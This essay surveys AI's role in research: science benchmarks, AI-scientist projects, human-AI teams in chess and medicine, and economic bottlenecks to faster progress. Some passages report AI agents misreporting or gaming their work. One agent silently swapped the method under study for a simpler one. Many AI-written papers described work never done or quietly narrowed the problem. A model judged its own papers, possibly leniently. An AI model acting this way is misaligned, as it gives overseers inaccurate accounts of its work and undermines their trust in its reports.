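Outside AI research, models also do best when people have already made the question precise. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer to 49, for less than $3 each on average. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. People are close to unnecessary for getting the result of a well-defined calculation, though in this test they had decided what was worth calculating.

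Biology is harder to automate because somebody has to make and test what the AI designs. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes new proteins that its general-purpose GPT-6 models designed by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised AI models for this work, and such models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Each protein was meant to bind, or stick, to a chosen target molecule, which is how many drugs begin to act. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets.

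About 11 per cent of the designs worked, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. That rate would be hopeless for bridges, but it is useful when a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one of 20 would bind is:

1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90

Designs for the same target may fail for the same reason, so the real chance could be lower. A protein that binds is also far from being a medicine. But laboratory tests show clearly whether a protein binds, so AI can make progress here without being right most of the time.

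### Research from start to finish

Systems that developers call "AI scientists" attempt whole research projects, from idea to finished paper. Trehan and Chopra described four such attempts in January 2026, using models that are now well out of date. People chose the fields, asked researchers who had written earlier papers which of the AI's ideas were worth pursuing, and stopped most of the failed experiments. Three of the four projects failed. In one of these, the coding agent hit time limits after 1 per cent of the training and replaced the method under study with a simpler one. A conference for AI authors accepted the paper from the fourth project, after people had toned down its claims.

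By September, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) could leave much more of the work to AI agents. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, they gave groups of agents a topic, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. In a sixth area, which needed a laboratory, the agents could only propose experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, though they estimated that a full review would take them months. So agents can choose their own smaller problems within a field and often get correct results, but it is still unknown how many of those results are new or worth having.

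A stricter test gave much worse results. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems from specialists at US national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the specialists' conditions. An automated judge failed 114 of them on scientific honesty, mostly because they described work the system had not done. In 21 cases the system had narrowed the problem without disclosing it, much as Trehan and Chopra's agent had.

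GPT-6 Astra did far better than the other systems. Eleven of its 15 papers passed the honesty check, while six of the nine systems failed it every time. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have judged its own papers more leniently. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on more ordinary work, using real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

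An AI agent that completes a research task without human help may still have needed it. In *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) let an agent built on a small model, GPT-5-mini, ask a user for advice during ten research tasks. It asked one question in total and tended to make assumptions instead, even when it lacked something essential. They also classified 19 AI-scientist systems by how people mainly give feedback. In seven of them, people mostly judge the finished work, by which time a wrong assumption may already have spoiled it.

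### Do the agents share blind spots?

Adding agents helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten agents overlooks a certain flaw 20 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten overlook it is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰) if their mistakes are independent, but 20 per cent if they always overlook it together.

Sun and colleagues' results suggest that different models' blind spots overlap. On 49 of the 248 SciPivot questions, all five models chose the wrong plan, whichever order the plans came in. The models' error rates in that comparison ranged from 40.5 to 70.8 per cent. Multiplying the five rates gives about 7.6 per cent, so independent mistakes would have produced at most about 19 such questions. Using several companies' models is evidently not enough to make their errors independent, though some overlap is natural because some questions are harder for every model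 and three of the five models came from OpenAI.

Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for a similar effect across science as a whole in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), which covered 41.3 million papers. According to a summary by Bisht and colleagues, who found that different models propose similar hypotheses, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. This is probably because AI works best where data are plentiful, so people who use it move towards questions that already have plenty of data.

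This is a correlation, and ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Most of the papers also predate AI agents, so the study mostly covers topics that people chose. Agents that choose their own topics could narrow science further, or their developers could direct them to neglected ones. The developers of Atria Dawn found that the same agent explored far more widely when researchers guided it with their own questions and preferences. So for now, differences between people are one source of variety in what agents try.

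### Could AI replace AI researchers in 2027?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, expects AI to be capable of replacing even the best human AI researchers soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all the authors thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development by a lot. Previously, the earliest forecast among them had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

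In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's three-month doubling time into an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model. The model's probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its middle estimate for the arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in real AI research as it does on their small, easily scored tasks.

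That assumption is the weakest part of the case for 2027. The best AI researchers choose problems, notice when a measurement is wrong and abandon projects that looked promising. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance on TASTE, but TASTE may be a poor test of these abilities, and models have improved very quickly at others.

If 2027 ends without such a system, the forecast will have failed, unless companies have slowed down on purpose. Evidence against it could appear by the middle of the year, if Anthropic still puts none of its work at level 5 or Google DeepMind's index is still rising at its old rate. It would also count against the forecast if new models kept choosing the plans that senior researchers had to correct, and even more so if models kept improving at TasteVal but lost their lead whenever they had to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

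## Does a person working with a strong AI do better than the AI alone?

An AI system that outperformed every human researcher might still do better work with a human researcher's help. Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. It requires the person to have relevant knowledge that the machine lacks and to be able to tell when to overrule the machine.

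Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 questions right. A person reviews the answers and overrules 10 of them, correcting three of the AI's five errors but replacing seven right answers with wrong ones. Together they score 95 + 3 − 7 = 91. The person had useful knowledge about three questions, but she couldn't distinguish them from the seven where she only thought she knew better. If she would have scored 80 by herself, the AI has helped her a lot, and she may not notice that it would have scored higher without her.

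She breaks even when she corrects as many answers as she spoils. In the example she corrects 60 per cent of the machine's errors and spoils about 7.4 per cent of its right answers. If those two rates stay the same, the machine's accuracy at the break-even point is:

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.074) ≈ 0.89

She improves any machine that is right less than about 89 per cent of the time and makes any better one worse.

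| Machine alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 5.9 | 86.1 |
| 89 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 89 |
| 95 | 3 | 7 | 91 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 7.3 | 92.3 |

As the machine improves, the person has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that they could make wrong. To improve on a machine that scores 95, this person would have to make fewer than one in 32 of its right answers wrong. For a machine that scores 99, it would have to be fewer than one in 165. The pair's score still rises as the machine improves, so anyone who looks only at that score will think the arrangement is getting better.

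In practice the rates would change too, because people may also miss the errors that remain in a very good machine. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives the example of a made-up hospital where doctors are wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and the AI model in 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7 per cent of cases, but the actual figure in the example is 1.5 per cent because some cases are hard for both.

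*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that when partners' judgements are too closely correlated, no method of merging their answers based on confidence can beat the better partner. That limit applies to combining finished answers, but *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that partners who exchange information can also arrive at an answer neither had proposed.

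### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess players have tried working with strong AI for longer than anyone else. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a year later Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines.

Both versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer that most people expected to win easily, failed to reach the quarter-finals of the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament (ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*). Six of the eight quarter-finalists were teams of titled players with computers. Only one was a machine playing alone, and a grandmaster with a weaker machine outclassed it (ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*). Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*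 (2010) that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, whereas a grandmaster normally needs at least 2500. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers had mattered more than skill at chess. In terms of the two conditions, the amateurs probably knew less about chess than their computers did, but they knew how far to trust each computer in a given position.

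Two years later the machines were catching up. A 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing with no human help, came first in the stage before the final of the sixth tournament, which had 112 participants (Nickel 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). But human-computer teams finished ahead of it in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, won, and three other human-computer teams finished half a point behind him. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* gives much of the credit to opening moves that the teams had prepared in advance, knowledge that the machine lacked.

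It is less clear when the human contribution faded. The writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle chess event, teams of people and computers won 53 games and computers alone won 42, though such totals depend on how many of each took part. By 2017, computers alone had overtaken even the best teams, according to a medical essay described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so the results can't show whether the people are contributing anything.

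Even so, people remained useful in chess for at least ten years after a machine beat the world champion. They might remain useful for longer in research, because they have more to add there. In chess, everything that matters is on the board, and a program can learn by playing against itself, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. A researcher may know that an instrument is faulty, that a similar experiment failed and nobody published it, or that customers want something other than what they asked for. Even a very capable machine can't use this information if it hasn't received it. On the other hand, Cramton and Stephen learned within hours whether they had been right to trust a computer's move, whereas researchers can wait years to find out.

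### A hundred experiments and an update

Chess teams volunteered and prepared carefully. For a more ordinary sample, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

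That comparison is demanding, since somebody deciding in advance whether to use a person or a machine might not know which is better. It is still the right one for complementarity, and the average hides a large difference:

| | Pair compared with the better partner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
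| Creation tasks | +0.19 |

One group of researchers used the same experimental design and a 73-per-cent-accurate AI for two tasks. People identified birds correctly in 81 per cent of cases alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right in 55 per cent of cases alone and 69 per cent with help, so they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they analysed, so the results depended heavily on that judgement.

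In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that a creative task often has an inspired part and a routine part, which the person and the AI can divide between them. Creation tasks are the closest thing in the analysis to invention, but the resemblance is limited, because a text or an image doesn't have to withstand physical conditions such as the 200 atmospheres in Bosch's reactor.

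All these experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly tested AI systems far weaker than today's. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked small samples. The update includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the pair again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

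The loss looks bigger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. It is safer to conclude only that better AI hasn't eliminated the loss. Pairs did relatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task rather than both attempting all of it. The researchers warn that this is only an association, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

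A person and an AI can do better together on a decision task than either does alone, although the average pair doesn't. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order, with recommendations from a standard optimisation program. Those who also had a language model's advice scored about 10 per cent higher than people without it or the model alone, whichever scored higher.

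### Doctors, AI and both

Medicine has some of the best three-way comparisons, because researchers can often establish the correct diagnosis. One of the newest is *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 32 throat specialists and trainees judged the cause of patients' hoarseness before anyone had looked at the larynx. Each clinician listened to recordings of 25 patients and chose one of seven categories for each. One to two weeks later, they saw the same cases again with an AI model's assessment and could change their answers.

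The clinicians' accuracy rose from 49.8 to 56.8 per cent. The AI alone was right in 67 per cent of the same 800 assessments. The clinicians' final answers were right in about 30 per cent of the cases that the AI got wrong, and wrong in about 30 per cent of the cases that it got right. At those rates, the clinicians would be more accurate than the AI only if it was wrong more than half the time. The study wasn't randomised, and some of the clinicians' improvement may have come from having a second look.

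Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a smaller gap with 46 physicians answering questions about skin disease. The physicians corrected the AI in 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong, but answered wrongly in 67 of the 644 where it was right. At those rates, physicians using an AI would do better than the AI alone only if its accuracy were below about 76 per cent, and this AI was right 87.5 per cent of the time. The physicians also had trouble telling when to overrule it. When the AI contradicted a physician's right answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases if the AI's sources seemed not to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they seemed to.

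The pattern also appears in *RareLens* (2026) and in two randomised trials that used versions of GPT-4. *RareLens* studied care for rare diseases and counted a case as a success only if every stage went right. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* describes the earlier trial, in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused those cases with 70 physicians.

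| Study | Physicians alone (%) | Physicians with AI (%) | AI alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 49.8 | 56.8 | 67 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| *RareLens* | 0.8 | 10.0 | 21.3 |
| Everett and colleagues | 75 | 82 or 85 | 87 |
| UVA Health | 73.7 | 76.3 | over 92 |

The AI alone has the highest score in every row, although its lead in Everett and colleagues' trial was small enough to be due to chance. Their system had the AI and the physician analyse each case separately, then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians in the earlier trial had an ordinary chatbot and gained almost nothing from it. How people work with an AI can evidently matter a lot, as it did for Cramton and Stephen, but the better method only brought the physicians roughly level with the AI.

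Researchers disagree about whether the doctor or the AI should go first. Amoei and colleagues want doctors to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that each can catch the other's mistakes. In Everett and colleagues' trial, however, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Going second probably led physicians to adopt more of the AI's answers, which raises their scores as long as the AI is better than they are. It may also make them less able to notice when the AI is wrong. Physicians also influenced the AI's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it went second, and 3 per cent when it went first.

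Another option is to divide the work between the person and the AI. A study of 227 radiologists found that AI help didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave the AI's input too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, has proposed that the AI read the X-rays it can read with high confidence and clinicians read the rest, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.

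In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay that dated the end of human-computer chess teams to 2017, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct it will probably make care worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care, and that nearly all the evidence comes from written cases and simulations.

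In a written case, the doctor and the AI have the same facts, so the doctor has little chance to contribute anything the AI doesn't know. The clinicians in Hou and colleagues' study had only the recordings, measurements and patient information that the model had. A doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient, notice that he is frightened, and ask another question. We can therefore learn a good deal from these experiments about whether doctors can judge when to overrule an AI, but much less about what doctors know that an AI with only the records would miss.

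### When there is no answer key

Researchers in these studies could count how often people corrected the AI's wrong answers and how often they spoiled its right ones, because someone already knew the right answers. Inventors have no list of right answers to check against, so what these results imply for invention depends on whether there is another way to reject bad ideas.

In mathematics, a person can add to a strong AI's results without knowing which of their own suggestions are good, because the proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs. Suppose an AI would prove 30 of 100 conjectures by itself. A mathematician makes 55 suggestions, of which five lead to proofs the AI would have missed and 50 lead nowhere. Together they prove 35, provided that the bad suggestions don't use up computing time the AI needed for its own 30. To contribute, the mathematician only has to know something the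 AI doesn't. Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis may be an example. The same reasoning applies to catalysts and proteins when a laboratory can test both the person's candidates and the AI's.

A diagnosis is different because the patient gets one treatment plan, so choosing the doctor's answer means giving up the AI's. Many of the larger decisions in research are similar. A laboratory that spends three years on one problem can't spend them on another, and it may never learn what the other would have yielded. Someone who overrules an AI in such a decision could be making it worse, like the person in the worked example, without anyone being able to tell.

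For now, people probably still help with these decisions. In the TASTE test, experts seemed to predict one another's preferences between research proposals better than any model did. Human-AI pairs did best in the 2024 meta-analysis when people were better than the AI at the task, which may be true of these choices. The benefit could disappear as models' research judgement improves, unless people still know things that the models don't.

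TasteVal compared experts against AI models, so its results can't show whether an expert and Claude Opus 5.5 together would need less computing than Opus 5.5 alone. Researchers could start to test this with little extra work by adding mixed teams, since the tasks and scoring already exist.

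## If machines did all the thinking, what else would hold progress back?

Even if machines did all of a project's thinking better than any person or mixed team could, the project would still take time. An experiment on growing cells can't finish before the cells have grown, however quickly the machines planned it.

Suppose a project takes 80 days of thinking and 20 days of experiments. If machines think 100 times faster than people, the thinking takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8 days instead of 100, which is about 4.8 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the 20 days of experiments would remain, so faster thinking alone can't make the project more than five times as fast.

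If a person also needs five days to check the result, the project takes 105 days with the original thinking speed and 25.8 with the faster thinking. The gain falls to about 4.1 times, and it couldn't exceed 105 ÷ 25 = 4.2 even if thinking took no time. The check still takes five days, but its share of the project rises from less than 5 per cent to 19 per cent. Economists would call both the check and the experiments weak links, because each limits total output and doing more of another task can't replace it.

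### How well can machines substitute for people?

The example assumes that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. Sometimes it can, as when a chemist rules out half the candidates on paper. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. For machine input *M* and human input *H*, with equal weights, it is:

output = (½*M*^ρ + ½*H*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

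If *H* stays at 1 and the exponent ρ is −1, the formula simplifies to 2*M* ÷ (*M* + 1), which approaches 2 as *M* grows but never reaches it. If ρ is 0.5 instead, the formula becomes (½√*M* + ½)², which grows without limit.

| Machine input | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 2,550 |

With no human input, output is zero if ρ is −1 but a quarter of *M* if ρ is 0.5. Output has a ceiling if ρ is negative but not if it is positive. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), and the ceiling exists whenever this elasticity is below 1.

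The research project without the check is a case of ρ = −1 with unequal weights, because the days spent on each step add up. If *M* is the speed of thinking and *H* the speed of experiments, the project's speed is 1 ÷ (0.8/*M* + 0.2/*H*). With *H* fixed at 1, the project's speed can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

### Weak links in a whole economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used functions of this kind in 2017 to study AI and economic growth. In their model, people and machines produce goods and ideas by combining many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of the tasks. The economists found that the remaining human tasks could hold growth down, but that growth could become explosive if machines took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

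Human labour stops limiting output only when machines take over every task. Suppose a product needs 100 hours of human work, one for each of 100 tasks. If machines do 50 of the tasks at negligible cost, the same workforce can make twice as many products. If machines do 90, it can make ten times as many, and if they do 99, a hundred times as many, but the one remaining hour of human work still limits output. Growth could therefore stay modest for a long time while machines took over most of the work.

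Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) looked for this pattern in American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. A firm that replaces a worker with a machine that costs the same gains nothing at first. It gains later because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at a given task, an advantage that doubles about every 23 years. If machines had kept to the tasks they did in 1950, the private sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. To get this figure, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

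They then projected the model forwards. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, meaning that growth becomes too fast for the equations to describe sensibly. These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), written a few weeks before that version of the paper, drew on the same paper to describe a growth explosion that might become detectable only after 2100.

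Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but Jones adds that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so by the same reasoning an infinite supply of today's software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

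### Why today's weak link may not last

The software calculation assumes that software would keep doing only what it does now. With an unlimited supply, people might also use it to drive lorries and run laboratories, and those tasks would then stop being weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar objection. It forecasts economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another 2026 model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about how soon machines can do the remaining tasks.

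Simulation has already removed one bottleneck. Biologists used to need months or years of laboratory work to find the shape of a single protein, and in about 50 years they had published fewer than 200,000 structures. By 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. But AlphaFold learned from the structures that biologists had measured, and few other fields have so much reliable data.

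Robots can speed up experiments that nobody can simulate. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days, searching for a catalyst that uses light to make hydrogen from water. At that rate, the 20,000 tests that took Bosch's team years would take about eight months. But interpreting the results may then become the slow step. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the X-ray data and argued that the lab had misidentified most of these materials and that the rest were already known.

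Scientists already seem to be producing ideas faster than they can test them. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. James Zou of Stanford, who builds automated virtual labs, told Hall that machines are mostly limited to running some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

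Companies are trying to change this. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a Ginkgo Bioworks service that prices an experiment from a plain-language description and runs it on automated equipment. In a survey of 300 industry leaders cited in the same article, 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1 per cent saw it delivering value in the wet lab, where people handle physical samples.

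A company can also rearrange a task so that it needs less human time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models firms in which AI carries out a chain of steps and a person checks only the final output. Spending half a day checking each of ten steps would take five days, whereas one check at the end might take a day. The example project would then take 21.8 days instead of 25.8. But an error in an early step is harder to find at the end.

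### What does more intelligence buy?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took weak links seriously in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" and suggested thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much extra progress a little more intelligence brings when everything else stays the same. In the example project, making thought ten times faster saves 72 days, and making it ten times faster again saves only another 7.2.

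Amodei listed several things that might hold back a very intelligent machine: cells and animals grow at their own pace, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits can get in the way, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He expected these limits to constrain the machine at first, but thought it would later find ways around many of them. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

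Amodei forecasts a tenfold speedup, which is possible only if the steps that AI can't speed up take less than a tenth of the current total time. Clinical trials alone usually take far more than a tenth of the time needed to develop a drug, so his forecast depends on shortening them.

He argued that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and sample-size calculations support this. Suppose a disease kills 40 per cent of patients. Researchers need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drug that lowers this to 36 per cent, but only about 30 for a drug that lowers it to 10 per cent. A machine that designed much better drugs would therefore shorten trials even if the rules stayed the same.

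Safety is a bigger obstacle. Researchers have to give a drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000, however well the drug works. To learn what it does after five years, they have to wait five years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how little of the delay can come from design. Company and government scientists settled the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later. Nearly all the delay in 2020 came from making and testing the vaccine, and instant design would have saved only two days. Thinking had still mattered a great deal, because the scientists could work so fast only after years of earlier research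 on related viruses.

Eleven months was also far less than the decade or so a new vaccine usually takes. Companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Infections were so common that a trial of 30,000 people produced results within months. Money, reorganisation and the pandemic removed years of delay that had seemed an unavoidable part of testing vaccines.

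### Does AI research need more thought or more chips?

Experiments in AI research need computing power rather than patients or cell cultures. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models. If the supply of chips limits experiments, millions of automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results.

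In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for chips, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, the elasticity of substitution was about 2.6, so extra researchers could replace chips without limit. In another version, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the elasticity was close to zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips. Both versions rely on data from a period when nearly all the researchers were human.

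Small differences in the exponent ρ greatly change the ceiling on output. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(1/|ρ|), which is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has argued that chips impose a relatively mild limit, partly because better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs.

TasteVal gives more recent evidence for his side. In that test, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the chip time of the best human expert because it chose better experiments. But the tasks ran on a single chip for 40 hours, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Google DeepMind attributed much of Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power, which fits the opposite view. A company could test this by upgrading its AI researchers while keeping its computing power fixed. If progress sped up a lot, a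 shortage of chips would not be holding it back much.

### Delays that people could shorten

Construction can take years to start even when the design is ready. SunZia is a 550-mile power line that connects wind farms in New Mexico with Arizona. Its developers proposed it in 2006 but didn't start building until 2023, after planning, permits and disputes over the route. A machine could have written the environmental studies faster, but landowners, government agencies and courts would still have needed time to respond.

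Institutions slow down ordinary research too. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites a former official at the US National Institutes of Health who said that American scientists spend roughly 45 per cent of their time on administration. If that work took as long as it does now, scientists who could do everything else instantly would be at most about 2.2 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.45). AI can help with forms as well, but if every scientist can apply for more grants, somebody has to assess more applications.

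After a technology works, organisations still have to adopt it. American factories could buy electricity from power stations from the early 1880s, but electric motors drove less than 5 per cent of their machinery in 1900 and reached half only around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained that adoption was slow because owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large motor. They gained much more by giving each machine its own motor and arranging the factory around the flow of work, but this often required a new building.

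Something similar may be happening with AI. *AI is cutting hours of office work* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a survey of 6,000 workers in which 75 per cent said AI had made them more productive, while only 13 per cent of organisations had seen significant business gains. Glean, an AI company, sponsors the institute that ran the survey. The workers may also be mistaken about their own gains. In an early 2025 study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026).

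Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss delays like these in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They criticise both AI executives who assume that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If trials will slow down AI-designed drugs, for example, they want to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by accepting some tests on computers. The history of the Covid vaccine supports their view, since institutions caused much of the usual delay and then removed it.

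Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the rival view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived. The example of electricity counts only partly against that view, because AI, unlike an electric motor, could help redesign the organisations that use it. If firms built around AI from the start grew quickly and replaced older ones, the slow pace of change inside existing firms would matter less. Courts and regulators have no competitors to replace them, so delays there could last longer.

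### Human attention as a weak link

People also have to check what the machines produce. The survey of 637 scientists in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that AI saved people nearly seven hours a week. Among those who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains more than five. These are the scientists' own estimates, so METR's warning applies here too.

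Office workers seem to lose more. Those in the Los Angeles Times article saved about 11 hours a week but spent over six checking, correcting and rerunning the AI's work. Attention is also needed most where it is hardest to supply. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT and found that they followed up on about a third of its answers. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

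Tao thinks AI has made ideas very easy to produce, so evaluating them is now the bottleneck. In his essay on mathematics, he points out that journals, hiring rules and prizes all date from a time when proofs were scarce. He thinks automatic filters could save experts' attention by catching unclear or unverified papers early, but he doesn't believe publishing can do without human referees.

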